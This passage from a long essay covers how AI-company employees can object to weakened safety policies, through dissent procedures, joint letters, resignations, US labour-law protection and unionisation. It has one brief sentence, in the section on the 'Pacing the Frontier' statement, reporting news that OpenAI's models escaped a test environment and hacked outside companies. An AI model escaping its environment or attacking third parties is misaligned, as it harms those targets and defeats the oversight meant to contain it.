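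NRC staff seldom use either one. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) puts the total at about ten cases a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. Informal discussion may settle most disagreements, but fear also seems to play a part. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the agency, cites surveys of NRC staff in two publications. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15% were willing to raise a safety concern as a differing professional opinion, and *Chillin’ at the NRC* reports that nearly a fifth thought doing so would have negative repercussions.

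People who had used the procedures had reasons for that fear. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of staff who had raised formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had lost a promotion. Only 32% said that the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These are self-reports, but the agency's inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about reviews. The survey did not measure how often an objection changed the agency's decision.

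The problem was serious enough for the NRC to study it again. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) notes that the 100-page study was written by someone who had managed both procedures for many years. Congress later required the NRC to report on its follow-up to the study.

The agency complained mainly about delay. Mike King, its executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many objections had little to do with safety and that the agency had been slow to resolve them. In March 2026 the agency cut the target for differing professional opinions to between 11 and 21 business days, and the time for non-concurrences from 59 to between 11 and 15. It now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the issue, and frees the reviewers from other work. Two trial cases took 7.5 days on average,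 but two cases are too few to tell whether reviews can stay thorough at this speed.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for staff who disagree with foreign policy. Under the department's long-standing rules, an employee sends a message to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state. That office circulates the message to senior officials and must normally send the writer a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals but do not provide a panel like the NRC's, so the officials who run the policy can influence the reply.

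Officials who sent the best-known messages through the US State Department's Dissent Channel did not get what they asked for. In 2016, 51 officials urged military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not order them. In 2017, about a thousand signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary publicly replied that they should "get with the program" or go, which undercut the rule against reprisals even though he did not dismiss anyone. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could fall quickly, and it fell a month later. Such a channel can get a warning to an organisation's leaders, but they may still reject it or act too late.

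### What a procedure for safety policies would need

An AI company could adapt these procedures to revisions of its safety policy. The most important change would be to hear objections before the board votes, as the NRC does with non-concurrence, because a company will find it harder to back down once it has announced and defended a new text. Staff would need the draft, with the edits marked, perhaps ten working days before the vote. In an emergency, the company could adopt the change at once and hear objections afterwards, but the old text would return unless the board confirmed the new one.

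Someone who did not propose the revision should answer each serious objection in writing by a fixed date. At Anthropic that would rule out the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose revisions. The directors and the Trust, which the board already has to consult, would then receive the objection and the answer along with the draft. SB 53's quarterly summaries would often arrive too late for this, since a revision can take effect on the day the company publishes it.

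The NRC's experience also suggests a ban on reprisals needs someone to enforce it. Dissenters there complained most often about performance reviews, so when an employee objects, someone outside her line of management could check her next review. OpenAI already says it may contact people 30 to 45 days after certain misconduct investigations to ask about retaliation, and it could do the same for people who object to a policy.

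One reasonable argument a company could make against all this is that it would slow down policy changes. A four-week review of each of Anthropic's five 2026 versions would have taken 20 weeks in all. But most of the edits were small, and a company could sort objections by their importance to safety, as the NRC does. The February rewrite took a year, so a few more weeks would have been a small delay by comparison.

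Confidentiality is a harder problem because a draft can reveal what an unreleased model can do or where security is weak, and a leak could embarrass the company before it has decided anything. Anthropic could show a draft only to employees who already see its unredacted Risk Reports. That would still exclude most of the workforce, and the model rater would have to hope that someone in the group shared her objection.

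The company can also argue that staff review blurs responsibility. If a revision proves disastrous, the directors can blame the panel that endorsed it, and a panel that can block revisions controls decisions for which the directors must answer. The NRC deals with this by having the panel only advise, while a named official decides and gives reasons. A company that copied this arrangement would keep full control of its policy and could still refuse to restore the commitment, but it would have to explain why to the engineer.

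Until a company adopts a formal procedure for handling objections, an employee can put her objection in writing, ask a named person to reply by a certain date, and request that the directors see both the objection and the reply. A company can easily ignore such requests from one employee.

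## Acting together through letters, petitions and threats to leave

Three hundred engineers making the same request are harder to ignore than one. If the engineer in San Francisco finds colleagues who share her objection, they can write a joint letter, circulate a petition or threaten to leave together. They don't need a union or the company's permission. US labour law protects employees from retaliation for some joint protests, depending largely on the subject.

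### Where the pressure comes from

Few people know how to train or test the largest models, and a developer that loses a team of these specialists may fall months behind its rivals. A public protest can also put off recruits. If people join a company for its safety practices, as Amodei reports of Anthropic, some will turn it down once its own staff complain that it has abandoned one of those practices. Publicity also reaches customers, investors and legislators, who can press the company in their own ways.

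Managers take a threat to leave seriously if they think the signers would carry it out, which depends on how many would leave together and what they would lose. Even researchers with other offers may forfeit unvested shares, and some need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. An employee can prepare by writing down, when she joins, which events would make her resign. She will then find it harder to talk herself out of leaving once she has more to lose.

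### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to any staff who wanted to follow him, which put them in an unusually strong position. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. The signers warned that they might move to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

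This is the clearest case of AI staff forcing a decision on their employer, and it counts against the assumption that staff power favours caution. The staff helped to defeat OpenAI's board, which was the only body that could overrule the chief executive on safety grounds. The board controlled OpenAI on behalf of a non-profit and owed its duty to the organisation's mission, not to investors.

The employees who signed did not necessarily oppose safety. The directors had explained very little, and later reporting suggested they had acted because they thought Altman had misled them, not because of a particular dangerous model. Staff could reasonably think the company's collapse would help nobody. They also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion.

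Transformer names four people known for their concern about safety who appear not to have signed: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and Cullen O'Keefe. Leike did call on the board to resign. By the following May, none of the four still worked at OpenAI. An employee who wants a safety commitment restored should find out how many colleagues agree with her before she starts a petition, because if only 5% of the staff sign, managers can cite the number who didn't.

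### Google, from Project Maven to the Pentagon deal

Google's staff won their best-known victory in 2018, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of targeting. Thousands signed a petition asking Google to cancel the work and adopt a clear policy against building warfare technology, and several resigned. Google's leaders first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). They also published the AI Principles, which included a list of excluded uses.

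The Pentagon still got the technology, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. But the staff had obtained a published policy, and no later protest has produced one. They gained no control over amendments to it, so Google was able to delete the list in 2025.

In April 2024, Google employees staged sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and California. They opposed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Google kept the contract. It fired 28 people, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*. Google said that protesters had obstructed their colleagues' work, while the organisers said that some of those fired had not taken part. Unlike a letter, occupying offices gave Google a reason to dismiss the protesters that did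 not depend on their opinions.

Google staff wrote another letter in 2026, while the company was still negotiating the Pentagon deal that Turner tried to stop. The deal would let the military use Gemini models in classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse it. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) gives the number as "hundreds", citing the organisers, and a Google DeepMind researcher later told Nolan that the total had reached about a thousand.

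Google signed the deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer who signed the letter, said the main response to workers' concerns was to encourage them to trust leadership to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web.

The outcome differed partly because refusing had become riskier. In 2018 Google risked losing military business. When Anthropic refused similar terms in 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar language.

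Staff had also lost some leverage. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She added that Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

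Another DeepMind employee told The National that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and given non-answers at staff meetings. The employee, who supports the campaign for union recognition in London, suggested a research strike in which staff would stop improving Gemini. Unlike a petition, which a company can ignore with few consequences, a strike would do Google some harm every day it continued.

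### Letters across several companies

Companies often defend a weaker policy by pointing to what rivals will do. Staff of several companies can answer this argument together. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees published "We Will Not Be Divided" while the Pentagon was pressing both companies to accept what Anthropic had refused. The letter asked both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. This pressure would work better if each company expected the other to give in, so the letter was meant to show employees and executives at both that they had support across the industry.

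The number of signatures grew quickly:

- The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gives an early count of nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google.
- Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* found more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half had given their names.
- By 10 March, the total was nearly 900, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.
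- TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts it at almost a thousand.

Altman told his staff that OpenAI was seeking a contract with the same limits Anthropic wanted. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made a deal that allowed all lawful uses. Employees objected and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff pressure may have contributed to that concession, but the boycott makes it impossible to say how much. Google signed its own deal two months after the letter.

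In March, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit over the "supply chain risk" label (the count is from Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*). An amicus brief is a written argument from people who are not parties to a case. The employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. In May, Anthropic was still fighting the label in court. The employees asked nothing of Google or OpenAI in the brief, so neither company had to concede or refuse anything. Staff can use a brief to share their technical knowledge with a court, but only when a suitable case already exists.

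The largest joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026 and had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273. OpenAI employees contributed 394 of the signatures, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that October.

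"Pacing the Frontier" asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately, although some later coverage, such as the Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, described it as a call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they did not want a pause but did want the option of one.

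This made the statement easy for executives to support. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had itself called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), so many signers were agreeing with their employer.

In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all called for a slowdown, and American technology executives agreed to a voluntary safety code at the White House. The statement may have helped bring this about, but so may the news, published a week before the statement, that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. The statement did give staff a useful reply to the argument about competitors. If a company dropped its commitment to stop on the grounds that rivals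 would carry on, its staff can ask it to promise now to restore the commitment once a verified joint slowdown is possible.

### Has a protest restored a deleted commitment?

There is no public record of a staff protest restoring a deleted safety commitment. The Google protests and "We Will Not Be Divided" were mainly about contracts and uses of the technology. A contract has a named customer, and people outside the company can easily understand why an engineer might not want to help choose targets for drones. The deletion in the sample case is harder to organise around because it affects no model yet and may never affect one.

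One letter came close to asking Google to restore a deleted commitment. In February 2026, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Dean, according to The Decoder, asking for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that overlapped with the list Google had deleted a year earlier. Google did not restore the list. Its Pentagon contract says that Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits.

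There is no public record of a petition, open letter or other organised staff objection to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, but individual employees did comment. Drake Thomas, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, felt "something like mourning or grief" for the first version but thought the new one was better. He had three significant complaints about the new version but did not list them. He also regretted having helped give the impression that the old commitments were ironclad. His colleague Sam Bowman defended the change.

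Thomas also wrote that early discussion of the new approach was widely accessible to staff from January 2025, and that drafts were even more visible for at least three months before publication. This may help explain why nobody organised, since staff had time to argue and perhaps be persuaded, whereas many at Google did not know about the Pentagon deal. But the people who disliked the change most may have left, and others may have objected privately or kept quiet to protect their careers or shares. The public record does not show which of these mattered.

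In the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, a critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the old promise. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. A joint letter could supply those specifics if signers described what recruiters had told them about the policy and which job offers they had turned down.

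### Choosing the form of a letter

Signing by name makes a letter more credible but exposes the signers to retaliation. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter about the company's approach to AI without giving their names (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Readers have to trust the organisers' count when a letter is anonymous. As a compromise, "We Will Not Be Divided" let each signer choose whether to be named. Organisers can also hold back all the names until an agreed number of people have signed, so that nobody has to be the first to go public. In the sample case, the model rater has the most reason to stay anonymous because she is the easiest of the three to remove.

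Writing privately first lets executives change course without appearing to give in to a campaign, and it keeps confidential test results out of the press. But the New York Times soon reported the letter to Dean, so the signers of an internal letter should include only what they could defend in public.

A general appeal attracts more signatures than a specific demand, but executives can agree with it without changing anything. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from discussing risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for offering few details. The letter for the sample case should therefore demand that the developer restore the deleted sentence, rather than ask for a general commitment to safety.

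In October 2026, Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, asking the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI answered the next morning. The company restated its commitment to the assessors and agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping frontier models monitorable.

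However, the three had already lost their jobs. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" that the July petition used. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that she urged the remaining employees to take a stand. Anyone collecting signatures at OpenAI now has to persuade people who saw the dismissals, whatever the reason for them.

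### Whether shares compromise the signers

Many AI employees own shares in their company, so outsiders may doubt their motives. Habryka, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that the senior Anthropic employees who helped draft the old safety policy, and were probably involved in changing it, are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people could discuss the rewrite at length without mentioning such conflicts of interest. The 2023 OpenAI letter gives this doubt some support, because the signers were defending the value of their own shares as well as their chief executive.

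But some staff have acted against their financial interest. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to restructure. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Some of the twelve had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which may have offset some of the loss. Kokotajlo said he gave up OpenAI equity so that he could criticise the company after leaving.

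Employees who own shares in the company argue against their own financial interest when they demand a safety commitment that would cost it money, which makes their letter more credible. Readers have more reason to doubt shareholding employees when they support dropping such a commitment or say nothing. An organiser can ask signers to disclose that they hold equity so that readers can judge for themselves.

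### Resigning in public

Resignation is a last resort because an employee can use it only once and then loses her voice inside the company. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over its Pentagon deal. She objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal weapons acting without human authorisation, and said these lines "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI kept the deal, although it had promised to renegotiate parts of it.

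Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February did not stop the rewrite. His public letter was less specific, mentioning "interconnected crises" and pressure to set aside what mattered most. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which covers his departure and several others that week, expresses doubt that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" before leaving will slow the companies down. If a resignation letter named the clause its author wanted restored, journalists could at least ask the company about it.

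Resignations can also weaken the colleagues who stay, by leaving fewer people likely to sign a later safety petition. By May 2024, eight people known for their safety concerns had recently left OpenAI, two of them reportedly fired over alleged leaks. The company then closed the team where some of them had worked, which studied how to control AI more capable than people.

Some departures do bring change. After Liguori left Google DeepMind and spoke publicly about a contract term that barred her from criticising Google, the company told staff it would not enforce the term against former employees, according to Clubic. The OpenAI employees who left around the start of 2021 and founded Anthropic had a much larger effect, since OpenAI later adopted a safety framework broadly like Anthropic's. But the founders needed investors and years of work to have that influence, and most employees who resign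 over a policy won't have the money or time to do the same.

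## When US labour law protects a joint protest over safety policy

The engineer in San Francisco may want to sign a letter and keep her job. For an at-will employee, the most relevant law is section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Another section forbids employers from punishing them for doing so. A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces both.

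Staff don't need a union to use this right. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), the US Supreme Court ruled that the law protected non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop without first making a specific demand.

The Act protects a signer only if she is an employee it covers, acts with or for colleagues, and does so for mutual aid or protection. She can still lose that protection through disloyalty or misconduct. Whether the Act protects a protest over a safety policy will usually depend on whether its purpose counts as mutual aid or protection.

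### Who the Act covers

The Act does not cover the scientist in London because he works in Britain. It covers the model rater as an employee of the staffing firm, but would not if she were an independent contractor. She might also have a claim against the developer if it counts as her joint employer. In April 2026, the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of staff supplied by Accenture, and Google is contesting the ruling (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*).

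The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline, reward, assign or responsibly direct other employees. Authority to do any one of these things is enough, but routine coordination isn't. In *The Fremont Rideout Health Group*, the NLRB held that nurses who sometimes ran a shift were not supervisors, because they assigned colleagues to patients based on routine factors such as staffing ratios and continuity of care. A researcher who divides up experiments within a project is therefore probably covered, while a team leader who chooses whom to hire probably isn't.

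The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out, from the law's protection. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it applied this exclusion to professors who in effect ran the university's academic affairs. But the Court said that professionals don't become managers merely by using judgment in their own work, and noted that the NLRB treated engineers who led project teams as protected employees.

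By that reasoning, the Act covers an engineer who runs evaluations under a safety policy but not Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. It is less clear whether the Act covers senior researchers who draft the thresholds, or whose advice on releasing a model executives nearly always follow. The more influence a researcher has over the policy, the less likely the Act is to protect her when she objects to it. Many of the directors and vice presidents who signed the 2026 Google letter were probably not covered either.

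Some employers are also exempt. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers over an open letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk, and the NLRB issued a complaint against the company in January 2024. SpaceX argued that it came under the Railway Labor Act, which covers railways and airlines. The National Mediation Board, the agency for those industries, agreed in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), reasoning that SpaceX's rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners and that the company offers to carry cargo for anyone who can pay. The NLRB then dropped the case, according to Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026).

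SpaceX has since merged with the AI developer xAI, so people who train its models may have lost the protection of section 7. They could argue that the railway law does not cover them because their work is unrelated to transport. The National Mediation Board acknowledged in a footnote that a court had once refused, for that reason, to apply the law to airline employees who maintained a nuclear research station. The SpaceX engineers had not made this argument, so the Board did not decide the point.

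### Acting with colleagues

A letter that several employees write and sign together is plainly concerted. One person's message can also qualify if she speaks for colleagues or is trying to start group action, but a purely personal complaint does not. In May 2026 the NLRB upheld a ruling against an Apple software developer who had sent mass emails and Slack messages about her own problems with management, agreeing with the judge that she had raised only "personal gripes" (Campbell, 2026, *NLRB Affirms Decision Clearing Apple Of Unfair Firing Claim*).

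An employee who talks to a colleague before writing to her employer alone may still not be acting in concert. In March 2020 a nurse talked to a co-worker about shared isolation gowns and then wrote to her employer. An NLRB lawyer concluded that she had not acted in concert, because the conversation was not meant to lead to group action and the letter was about her own disgust and fears. An engineer who has to write alone should therefore ask colleagues to join her, say in the letter that she is doing so, and keep their messages about it.

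### What counts as mutual aid or protection

The Supreme Court read the phrase "mutual aid or protection" broadly in *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978). A paper company had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter on its property. The newsletter opposed a state "right-to-work" law, which would ban compulsory union fees, and criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The company controlled neither and already paid more than the proposed minimum. The Court still protected the newsletter's distribution, because minimum wages influence other wages and workers who support other workers may need their help later.

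Employees can therefore appeal to legislators, or join a letter with staff of rival companies, if they are trying to improve their position as employees. But the Court added that such action is not protected if its connection to their interests as employees is too remote.

In *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc* (2004), the NLRB found the link to working conditions too remote. During a heatwave in July 2002, two employees of a nursing home near Buffalo called a state hotline because residents seemed dehydrated. The home suspended both and later dismissed one. The NLRB held, by three votes to two, that the employees had acted together but that the Act did not protect them, because they were concerned about the residents and not about their own working conditions. A member who agreed with the result wrote that the Act "is not a general whistleblowers' statute". The majority commended the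 employees for the call and suggested that state whistleblower law might help them.

The majority relied partly on a 1980 case that is even closer to a dispute over safety policy. Employees of a home for troubled young people had objected to planned policy changes, which they thought would harm the children and the programme's quality. The NLRB found their protest unprotected too.

Health workers have won when the same problem affected their own jobs. The NLRB protected nurses who complained about staffing levels and an ambulance crew who refused to take out a vehicle without required equipment. The crew could have been sued or lost a professional certificate if a patient had been harmed. A federal appeals court upheld the ambulance decision and said that a complaint phrased entirely in terms of patients' welfare can still be protected if the situation relates to a working condition. In *Affinity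 Medical Center* (2015), the NLRB found that a hospital had broken the law by threatening and retaliating against nurses over forms for objecting to an assignment. AI staff could use a similar form when they think a task is unsafe.

The two dissenters in Orchard Park thought it illogical to separate patient care from the working conditions of the people who provide it. They also cited the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, who argues that employees who voice shared concerns about how their work affects the world are acting for mutual aid. On her view, section 7 would protect nearly any joint letter about a safety policy. The majority answered that Congress protected employees' interests as employees, and that this limit would disappear if concern about the product were enough.

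The Home Depot litigation shows how hard it can be to tell a political message from a workplace one. After staff at a store near Minneapolis had complained about racism there, an employee refused to remove "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a company apron. The administrative law judge who first heard the case thought the message related to the workplace "only in the sense that workplaces are part of society". The NLRB disagreed in 2024, holding that the refusal was a "logical outgrowth" of the earlier complaints.

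A federal appeals court set that decision aside in *Home Depot U.S.A., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025). The court held that special circumstances justified the ban, because the store was a few miles from where a police officer had murdered George Floyd, unrest had twice forced it to close, and managers had offered other ways to show support. It called the section 7 question difficult and did not answer it. An AI company could try the special circumstances defence against slogans on staff clothing or in customer meetings. That defence would be harder to apply to a letter that employees send to their own directors.

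### Two versions of the letter

Suppose the engineer and her colleagues are choosing between two drafts. One says deleting the commitment to stop training endangers the public. The other says it exposes staff to danger, legal liability, or work the company told them they would not have to do.

The public-danger draft is probably unprotected, for the same reason as the hotline call. An NLRB lawyer reached a similar conclusion in a recent case against Microsoft, which had dismissed two workers who had organised a protest at its headquarters against the war in Gaza. According to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*, the lawyer concluded in a memo that the dismissals were lawful because the protest wasn't clearly enough tied to their work. Such memos aren't binding precedent, and a safety letter is more closely related to its signers' work than a war protest is. But so was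 the nursing home employees' hotline call, which was unprotected.

The draft about staff is stronger because it concerns the signers' own jobs, though its three grounds are not equally good:

- **Unwanted work** is the best ground, since the tasks an employer assigns are a basic condition of employment. The company would reply that no model has crossed the threshold, so nobody's duties have changed. The signers could answer by naming the next training run and the people who would work on it.
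- **Danger** helps if staff face more of it than other people do, for example because they handle pathogens in laboratory trials or because spies might target anyone with access to the weights. If the danger is a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, the NLRB may see no difference between this draft and the other one.
- **Legal liability** is the weakest ground for most signers. The ambulance crew had certificates to lose, but AI engineers need no licence, and California's penalties for breaking a safety framework fall on the company. Someone who has to sign a safety statement that she believes is false has a better argument.

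The signers' own evidence could also defeat the claim. In Orchard Park, one of the employees testified that the call "wasn't for working conditions", and the majority used this against her. A company's lawyers would question the signers about their purpose and look through their old messages. Adding an insincere paragraph about working conditions would therefore be risky as well as dishonest. But signers can care about both the public and their jobs, and a letter can describe the effects on staff first and then the wider danger.

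Outsiders may find a letter about the signers' own jobs less persuasive than one about public safety, so staff have to decide how much persuasiveness to give up for legal protection.

### How a protest loses protection

In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. Under the rule that developed from this case, employees can criticise their employer in public if they make the connection to a labour dispute clear and are not disloyal, reckless or maliciously untruthful. They do not lose protection merely because they made an honest mistake.

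A public letter that calls a company's model dangerous and never mentions the signers' jobs looks much like those leaflets. Even a letter that mentions the dispute may not be protected. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against sandwich-shop workers who had campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick employees. That court, which later decided the Home Depot case, does not cover California, but an employer can appeal an NLRB order in any circuit where it does business. Writing to the company's directors is safer because it doesn't turn customers against the product.

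Misconduct during a protest is a separate risk. Mondaq's *The NLRB Goes On A Lion Hunt* explains a test favouring employers that the NLRB confirmed in September 2026. The NLRB's General Counsel, who prosecutes cases, must show that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that it played a part in the punishment. The employer still wins if it proves that it would have imposed the same punishment for the misconduct alone. A company that dismisses a protester for leaking test results would therefore need to show that it also dismisses employees whose leaks are unrelated to a protest. Staff can prevent this defence by keeping confidential material out of the letter and off personal devices.

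Section 7 usually protects a full walkout, although the company may be able to replace the strikers permanently. It generally does not protect staff who stay at work on full pay but slow down or refuse selected tasks.

### Cases against Google

The case that could have settled whether section 7 covers protests about a company's customers ended without a ruling. In 2019 Google dismissed several employees who had organised against its work with US immigration authorities, saying they had broken data security rules. The NLRB accused Google of illegally spying on workers and dismissing two of them to suppress activism (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). By September 2021 the NLRB's accusations covered five dismissals (Fortune, 2021).

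A trial began in August 2021 but stopped after some weeks because of a dispute over whether Google's legal chief had to testify. The remaining workers settled in March 2022 on undisclosed terms. Their lawyer told Dave and Love that the workers were emotionally exhausted. One of them, Kathryn Spiers, concluded that "there is no real recourse" against a company willing to fight in court (Masmoudi, 2022).

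In April 2024, about 50 workers whom Google had dismissed or put on leave after the Project Nimbus sit-ins went to the NLRB to seek their jobs back, according to Claims Journal (2024). An NLRB docket page, *Google/Alphabet* (2024), lists an open retaliation charge filed that June but does not mention the protest.

A complaint about pay was more successful. Managers at Google's data centre in South Carolina had called Tuesday Carne, a former worker there, "un-Googley" after she raised concerns about holiday pay. The Alphabet Workers Union (2023) announced that she obtained back pay and front pay (compensation for future earnings) in a 2023 settlement. Her case offers little encouragement to someone protesting about a safety policy, because pay is at the centre of what section 7 protects.

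### The NLRB's capacity and direction

A worker cannot sue under section 7 herself. She files a charge with an NLRB regional office, which investigates it for the General Counsel. If the General Counsel declines to prosecute, the courts won't review that decision. The NLRB's members rule only on cases the General Counsel prosecutes, so the agency's workload and politics affect a protester's chances as much as the legal tests do.

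The NLRB could not issue decisions for most of 2025 because President Trump had dismissed a member, leaving it without a quorum. It regained one in January 2026 and decided 390 contested cases in the fiscal year, the most since 2015. But its regional offices dismissed 8,561 charges, 49% more than the year before, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The NLRB Announced a Backlog Victory and Left Out the Dismissals* (2026). Dismissals made up 47% of closed cases, up from no more than about 30% in each of the previous nine years.

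New filing rules may explain part of the increase. Since December 2025, charges have waited on an unassigned list until workers supply a timeline, documents and witness details. Some union lawyers say offices have dismissed charges over technicalities. The agency says its standard for dismissal has not changed.

The NLRB has become less favourable to protesters since it ruled against Home Depot. In 2025 the acting General Counsel withdrew earlier guidance on protected concerted activity. Pierson-Scheinberg explains in *Top Five Labor Law Developments Of 2025* that, by custom, the NLRB overturns its precedents only when three members of the president's party agree. The Senate confirmed a third Republican in August 2026, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* expects the NLRB to reconsider many union-friendly decisions. The president can also dismiss members without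 cause, so the NLRB could lose its quorum again.

California passed a law to let its own labour board act when the NLRB cannot. The NLRB has asked a federal court to block the law permanently, according to Law360's *NLRB Seeks To Permanently Block Calif. Fill-In Law*, so the engineer may not be able to rely on it.

### Filing a charge and what it can win

The worker has six months from the retaliation to file a charge and have a copy served on the employer. Neither an internal appeal nor a government shutdown extends this deadline. She does not need a lawyer to file, but she should have her evidence ready, including the letter, the dismissal notice, the names of people who saw what happened, and any examples of colleagues who broke the same rule and kept their jobs.

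If she wins, the NLRB can order the company to reinstate her, pay the wages she lost and post a notice of employees' rights. It cannot fine the company or award punitive damages. It subtracts what she earned elsewhere from her back pay, so an engineer who quickly finds an equally well-paid job may receive little. The model rater, who might be out of work for longer, could recover a larger share of her lost pay.

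None of these remedies would restore the deleted commitment. Section 7 can protect staff who ask the company to reinstate it, but does not oblige the company to negotiate with them unless they have a union.

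## Winning union recognition and bargaining over the policy

An employer that recognises a union has to negotiate with it, but only on certain subjects. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to become the first at a leading AI developer to win recognition. They began after Google weakened a published policy. Staff at other AI companies in Britain could follow the same steps. But in Britain and the United States, an employer may be free to refuse to discuss its safety policy, even after recognising the union.

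### The campaign at Google DeepMind

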